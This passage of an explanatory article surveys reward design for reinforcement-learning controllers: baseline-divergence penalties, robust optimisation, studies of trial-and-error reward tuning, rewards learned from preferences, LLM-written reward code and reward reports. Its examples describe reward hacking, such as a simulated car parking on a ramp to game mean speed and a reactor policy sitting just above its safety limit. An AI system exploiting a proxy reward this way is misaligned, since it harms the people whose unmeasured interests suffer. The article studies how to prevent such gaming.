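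Laidlaw and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. For any penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities, however it is scaled, some system exists in which a policy improves its penalised score but does worse than the baseline on the true reward. In their proof, the new policy is twice as likely as the baseline to take a certain irreversible action at each step. Both probabilities are small, but over a long run they lead to very different outcomes.

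They tested both kinds of penalty on the simulated highway merge, pandemic and glucose tasks. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better. The action penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For the occupancy penalty, the table shows the best version in each task.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
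|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with action penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, the occupancy penalty closed 84% of the gap between the baseline and training on the true reward. The action penalty did almost as well, probably because parking on a ramp requires a clearly unusual action at every step. In the glucose task, where small changes in dose add up, the action penalty prevented the disaster but did not improve on the baseline, while the occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap.

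### Guessing the correlation

These are the best results from several penalty weights, and the team chose the weight for each method by looking at the true reward, which a plant designer can't do. The choice matters a great deal. In traffic, the state-and-action version of the χ² penalty gave −1.15 thousand with a λ of 0.00004, but −54.35 thousand with a λ a quarter as large, which is almost as bad as with no penalty. The formula leads to the better λ only if the designer assumes a correlation of 0.98.

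A cautious designer might assume almost no correlation, which makes λ equal to σ, the largest value the formula allows. This gave −1.85 thousand in the traffic task, still better than the baseline, and −12.20 in the pandemic task, about the same as the baseline. But in the glucose task it gave −113.3 thousand, much worse than the baseline's −72.6 thousand, so a stronger penalty is not always safer in practice. The theorem rules out such a result if training works perfectly, so the cause must be in the approximations, such as the discriminator's estimates or imperfect optimisation.

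Engineers could estimate the correlation by asking people to score a sample of the baseline's past operation. But these people may overlook the same measure the designer did, which would make the estimate too high.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* keeps the correlation assumption but trains the policy against the worst reward consistent with it. For a given policy, this worst case has an exact formula:

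r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

where m is the gain in the proxy, measured in the proxy's standard deviations. Subtracting m² means that the policy isn't penalised for the part of its change that directly raises the proxy. For the machine that runs hot more often, m is 0.46 and the guaranteed gain is 0.11 standard deviations, slightly above the 0.10 from the earlier theorem.

The 2026 paper also found that, in some tasks, policies trained with the earlier method's occupancy penalty still visited situations that the baseline had never visited, where the penalty should have been enormous. The discriminator had received too few updates to recognise these situations. More updates greatly reduced the visits, but training time doubled in the traffic task and rose about fivefold in the glucose task, from 7 to 37 hours.

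The new method did better than the old one when both were scored against worst-case rewards. On the true rewards, the paper claims only that the new method is competitive. The paper also acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose r. It tested values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose. This selection doesn't use the true reward.

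One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known measures and looks for the weights under which the policy does worst. Engineers can read these weights to see which measures the policy is most likely to sacrifice. This version lost some of its advantage when the evaluation included measures missing from the proxy, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions. The general method, which doesn't assume a list of measures, held up better. It is therefore the better choice for a designer who worries about omitted measures, although its worst-case reward is harder to interpret.

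### What the baseline never did

A policy that has to stay near the baseline can't discover a completely different way of running the plant. In the pandemic task, the best penalised policy closed only 21% of the gap between the baseline and a policy trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which some policy beats the baseline using only states and actions that the baseline visits, but the guaranteed gain never rises above zero. With a correlation of 0.6, the guaranteed gain is at most a third of √χ², or 0.17 standard deviations for the machine that runs hot more often.

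A penalty for departing from the existing controller suits a plant where engineers have already tuned that controller well. There is little to gain there from straying far, and a measure left out of the reward is more likely to get worse from the first step of training. If the existing controller is wasteful, the same penalty may preserve much of the waste.

Staying close to the baseline also preserves its faults. If the old heating controller kept a house damp, the learned one probably will too, and comparing the two will not reveal the problem. Human driving is also an imperfect baseline. When Cornelisse and colleagues penalised departures from recorded human driving, their simulated car caused fewer collisions but left the road more often.

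Unlike a list of constraints, an occupancy penalty can protect a quantity that nobody thought to list. If humidity is among the controller's observations, a policy that makes the house much damper incurs a penalty even though humidity appears in neither the reward nor the constraints. But the discriminator can compare only the quantities it receives. If a pump has no vibration sensor, a policy can wear it out while every recorded temperature, flow and valve position looks the same as under the old controller.

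## Rewards learned from preferences or written by language models

Keeping a policy close to a trusted controller limits the damage from a poor reward, but somebody still has to produce the reward. Most designers do this by trial and error, as the driving researchers did. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

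The team tested this on a small simulated task with a known true objective. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

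### Tuned to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 of these reward functions, ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed, and repeated the experiment with other training settings. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.

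Tau between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was only 0.07, so a reward function that beat another at 0.99 had only about a 54% chance of beating it at 0.8. Agents trained with one function were fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at 0.8, but for only about 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Among 107 reward functions written by people, tau between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

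A plant designer who tunes a reward at γ = 0.99 and later raises γ to account for slow wear may have to tune the reward again. Comparisons between algorithms are also unfair if the designer tuned the reward to suit one of them.

### Thirty experts with an hour each

The team then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All of them had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were.

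Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward, so the failures weren't caused by poor training. The share of rewards that led to the right behaviour was 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% when food and water were in opposite corners.

The most common mistake was to judge each situation by itself. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay by the water and drink forever, even though they seem to rank the situations sensibly. A hungry agent beside the water gets 0.3 a step, but if it goes for food, it may face a long, thirsty walk back at −1 a step. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

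Almost all of them (97%) added rewards for intermediate states, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone. Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded one that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

This was one toy task, and an hour is much less time than an engineer would spend on a plant. But a plant's reward has more terms, and the engineer has no known correct answer to check it against. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two versions of the reward. One states the true problem and stays fixed for evaluation, and the designer can tune the other to help training.

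### Learning weights from comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two outcomes than to put a price on each measure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such choices to fit a reward function. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the total reward for each outcome. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%.

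In an invented example, a plant produces 100 tonnes on day A but overheats for two hours, and produces 90 tonnes on day B without overheating. The current reward gives 1 point for every 10 tonnes and subtracts 0.3 for each hour of overheating, so A scores 9.4 and B scores 9.0. The model gives a 60% probability that the engineer prefers A, but she chooses B.

The algorithm then changes each weight by

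η × (1 − P(chosen)) × (amount in the chosen outcome − amount in the rejected one)

With a step size η of 0.5, the weight on ten tonnes falls from 1 to 0.70, and the penalty for an hour of overheating rises from 0.3 to 0.90. The probability of preferring B rises from 40% to 75%. The output needed to offset an hour of overheating rises from three tonnes to about thirteen, although the engineer never specified this trade-off. Her choice shows only that two hours of overheating matter more to her than ten tonnes of output. Further comparisons would narrow the range of trade-offs consistent with her preferences.

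The learned reward can reflect only what the engineer sees. If the record of day B leaves out a vibrating pump, her choice gives no information about vibration. Comparisons between runs of equal length also can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, because it cancels out in R(B) − R(A). As with the microreactor, that constant can determine whether a policy earns more reward by ending a run early.

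### An expert's preferences for a penicillin reactor

*Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026) tested the method on a simulated reactor in which microorganisms make penicillin. The controller sets how fast sugar or another substrate flows in. Too much substrate slows the microorganisms' growth. The controller should maximize the penicillin made in a fixed time while keeping the concentration of microorganisms below 3.7 moles per litre, so that they get enough oxygen.

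The team started with a neural network that imperfectly imitated a predictive controller. They cut 350 ten-minute snippets from past runs and collected 2,133 preferences between pairs of them. The team turned an expert's habits in choosing between snippets into rules, such as rejecting any snippet that broke the limit, and software applied these rules to the clear cases. The expert judged the rest, including trade-offs between more penicillin now and more microorganisms to make it later.

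They then improved the network with three different rewards. The standard reward was the amount of penicillin minus the squared change in the feed, with a heavy penalty for breaking the limit. The preference reward came entirely from the comparisons. The hybrid reward added a learned correction to the standard formula, so that the total fitted the preferences. For each reward, the team trained 25 policies and reported the best three. The third column below is calculated from their results:

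| Controller | Best return | Mean of best three |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.4 | – |
| Preference reward | 106.8 | 105.6 |
| Standard reward | 108.9 | 106.3 |
| Hybrid reward | 110.1 | 105.1 |
| Predictive controller | 116.2 | – |

The hybrid reward produced the best single policy but the lowest average of the three. Returns also varied by about 20 points between starting conditions, so the table doesn't show that preferences improved production. The table also isn't a fair test of what the preferences added, because Gerold and colleagues measured return with the standard formula, leaving out the penalty for violations.

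The clearest benefit, which the table does not show, is that the hybrid reward gave lower scores to high substrate levels. The standard reward ignores substrate concentration, and the team had seen some policies get stuck overfeeding the reactor. They included snippets from those policies in the comparisons. The expert's preferences then corrected the omission, but only after the team had noticed the overfeeding and shown it to the expert.

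The learned reward also depended on the length of the snippets. A label applies to a whole snippet, so one bad minute lowers the score of the good minutes in it. Five-minute snippets produced a reward that located the limit more precisely but gave too little credit for the growth that makes penicillin later. With 20-minute snippets, the reward credited growth, and the best policy reached a return of 111.5 but broke the limit 283 times in 15,000 steps. A mixture of 5-, 10- and 20-minute snippets gave three policies with returns of about 108 and no violations.

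Gerold and colleagues also trained the policy directly on the preferences, without a reward. The best return rose to 112.2, but that policy broke the limit 1,857 times. The violations averaged only 0.016 moles per litre because the policy settled just above the limit. For a real reactor, the team would have to set the limit lower or enforce it separately.

### The written reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design in 2017. Booth and colleagues describe its central idea as treating a reward that somebody has written as an observation about the true goal. The results of Booth's group support this view, since many experts wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones.

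A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and keeps it because it leads to good behaviour there. A candidate for the true reward is therefore plausible if it also gives that behaviour a high score. The designer's choice of reward gives no such evidence about situations they never considered, so several very different candidates may remain plausible.

Suppose a designer tests a heating reward in a dry winter. One candidate for the true reward ignores humidity, and another subtracts 5 points for each damp hour. The tests contained no damp hours, so both candidates fit equally well. In a wet spring, the controller could save 2 points of energy by leaving the house damp for an hour. The written reward favours this. Averaged over the two candidates, however, the change is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 points, so a policy trained on the average would keep the house dry. (A more cautious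 designer could use the worst candidate instead of the average.)

If the tests had included damp hours and the designer had left the reward unchanged, the method would treat this as evidence that dampness doesn't matter. That inference fails if the designer wasn't looking at humidity. The method also can't protect humidity if no candidate reward includes it, because it makes a policy cautious only about unfamiliar values of measures that the candidates include.

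### Language models that write reward code

Language models can take over much of the writing and tuning. Eureka, a system from the chip company NVIDIA, set the pattern in 2023. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, describe how it works:

1. A language model receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes a batch of reward functions as Python code.
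2. The system trains a policy with each one and scores the policy with a fitness measure that a person has defined, such as the share of successful attempts.
3. Software summarises the training in words, including how each term of the reward changed.
4. The language model uses this summary to revise the best candidate, and the cycle starts again.

Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on most of its test tasks. Later systems search more widely. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges candidate reward functions in a tree, so the language model can return to an earlier version or combine parts of several good ones. On 17 simulated robot tasks, this worked better than Eureka's method, which builds on the best candidate from each batch.

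Both systems need a fitness measure supplied from outside, which can be incomplete in the same way as a reward. If it counts a factory's output but ignores wear, the search will keep whichever reward function produces the most output, even if another candidate included a sensible penalty for wear. The reward code may then look thorough even though the selection still favours output at the expense of the equipment.

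Cardenoso and Caarls let language models derive the fitness measure from a written description of the system and its aim. Their method matched or beat Eureka in their tests, but the average reward function it generated failed, so they had to run the search several times to find good ones. The method also depends heavily on the written description. If an operator doesn't mention pump wear, it will be left out unless the language model adds it unprompted.

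### Routing data between satellites

In *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026) applied such a loop to a simulated communications network of 140 satellites. Each satellite is a separate agent that chooses the next satellite for every packet.

The first prompt describes the routing problem and the objective but doesn't list the simulator's variables. One language model proposes a reward. A second model either turns the reward into code or sends it back with a list of variables the simulator can't supply. After a policy has trained with the reward, a third model turns the results into advice for the next version. The team ran the loop once with GPT-5.4 and once with Claude Opus 4.6.

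The fitness measure was goodput, the amount of data delivered per second. The search stopped as soon as a candidate reward achieved higher goodput than one written by experts, which took three rounds. Training with each candidate reward lasted 0.2 seconds, or about 35,000 steps. Casas and colleagues then trained new agents with the chosen rewards for one second and tested them for 12 seconds without further learning. The table shows averages over ten runs. Path stretch is the number of hops a packet takes divided by the smallest possible number.

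| Reward | Goodput (Mbps) | Delay (ms) | Path stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 1,452 | 85.7 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,324 | 88.4 | 1.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 | 85.1 | 1.49 |

Both generated rewards beat the experts' goodput during the search but fell below it in the longer test. One likely reason is that the network barely moved during the search, since a satellite travelling at 7.6 kilometres a second covers only 1.5 kilometres in 0.2 seconds. Choosing a candidate based on one good short result also tends to overstate its quality.

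Goodput varied so much between runs that the differences in it could be due to chance. The longer delays and paths under the GPT-5.4 reward are harder to explain by chance. The language model received delay and path stretch as feedback, but neither affected when the search stopped. Casas and colleagues leave stopping rules that use several objectives to future work. Their three measures don't cover the satellites' energy use or how evenly service is divided between ground stations.

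The Claude reward was more elaborate than the experts'. It compared each neighbouring satellite with the alternatives and penalised every hop, with a further penalty for packets that bounced back and forth. No one had to write rewards by hand, although the search used the experts' result as its target. The loop automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues studied. It tuned its rewards to one constellation and one algorithm with fixed settings, so they may work less well with other constellations, algorithms or settings.

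### Preferences over imagined outcomes

Training a policy for every candidate reward is expensive, and collecting examples of bad operation from a real plant is dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoid both. Their method, called EARS, builds a reward without running the system at all:

1. Two copies of a language model, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss what people might want. They turn the answers into a short list of measures, each with Python code and a plausible range for its total over a run.
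2. The program invents outcomes by drawing random totals from these ranges. In the pandemic task, one might combine few critical cases with a long strict lockdown.
3. It selects a pair of outcomes whose ranking is still uncertain. The two outcomes differ in at most two measures, which should make them easier to compare.
4. A person or a program chooses the better outcome, and the weights are refitted to all the choices so far.

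The team tested EARS on the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulators that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used in 2022, with two reference rewards for each. They scored each generated reward by its trajectory alignment coefficient, which is Kendall's tau between the generated reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs and the reference reward's ranking of the same runs.

Four runs, for example, form six pairs. If the generated reward reverses one pair, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Ignoring ties, a coefficient of 0.85 means that 92.5% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.27 means 63.5%.

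In one set of tests, a program chose outcomes using the reference reward, and no human labelled preferences in any of the tests. Reference rewards can't score imagined totals directly, so the team fitted a substitute to the same 500 runs that they later used for scoring, which may make the results look better than they are. When they skipped the first step and used the simulator's raw observations instead of the short list of measures, the coefficients on the two glucose objectives fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07, so the short list matters a great deal.

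In the more realistic tests, a language model made the choices after reading a written brief. The comparison was with direct prompting, in which a language model reads the same brief and writes the reward in one go. Another language model had written the briefs from the reference rewards. The realistic brief describes aims and priorities as a careful person might, and the detailed one also gives trade-offs, often as numbers. These are averages over three repetitions:

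| Reference reward | Direct, realistic brief | EARS, realistic brief | Direct, detailed brief | EARS, detailed brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, patient's health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, mean speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

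(The table leaves out the sixth reward, a pandemic objective that includes political cost. With the detailed brief, EARS reached only 0.32 on it and direct prompting did worse.)

EARS made the biggest difference on the patient's health, where a more detailed brief didn't help direct prompting. This suggests that the difficulty lay in turning words into a formula. Both methods did poorly on traffic with safe distances. They reproduced the mean-speed objective almost perfectly, but cars trained on that objective learned to park on a ramp. A high coefficient shows only that a generated reward agrees with the reference, which may itself be a bad reward.

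The coefficient also depends on which runs it ranks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used runs from policies at various stages of training on the reference reward. These may include few of the strange behaviours that a policy would find by exploiting the generated reward. Human driving records also contained few such behaviours, which made mean speed look like a good proxy. The coefficient also counts every reversed pair equally, whether the generated reward swaps two similar days or ranks a disastrous day above a normal one.

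Training policies on the generated rewards and checking them against the reference would be a more direct test, but the team thought it would take too many resources. They also don't know whether people can sensibly judge imagined outcomes, some of which are physically impossible. For example, an engineer might struggle to choose between two days on which a boiler produces full steam without burning fuel.

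### What to record when a reward enters service

The penicillin reactor, the satellites and the EARS tasks were all simulations, so they don't show how learned or generated rewards behave over years in a working plant. Operators will have to monitor their systems to find out. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 proposal by Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues, provides a structure for this monitoring. Besides the log of changes, a report lists the measures the system optimises, other measures that people watch but don't optimise, and the events that should lead to a revision.

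For the heated house in Madrid, the central part might look like this. The entries in the last column are invented:

| Measure | How the controller treats it | Review the reward if |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | In the reward, weight 0.75 | The electricity tariff changes |
| Degrees outside the comfort band | In the reward, weight 0.25 | Rooms are outside the band for over 10 hours a week |
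| Compressor starts | Not in the reward; limited by half-hour steps | Starts rise 20% above last winter's |
| Humidity | Observed, not in the reward | Any room stays above 70% for a day |
| Carbon dioxide | Not in the reward | Residents complain of stale air |

The third row works only if someone counted compressor starts before the learned controller took over. Operators therefore need to spend at least a season under the old controller recording the measures that the reward leaves out.

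The report should also explain where the reward came from. For a hand-tuned reward, it should list the versions the designers rejected and the algorithm and discount factor they used while tuning. For a reward learned from preferences, it should record who made the choices, which measures they saw, and which choices a rule or a language model made for them. If a language model wrote the reward code, the report should include the prompt, the model's version and the fitness measure used to select the final version of the code. An engineer who later finds a worn pump can use this record to check whether anyone considered pump wear.
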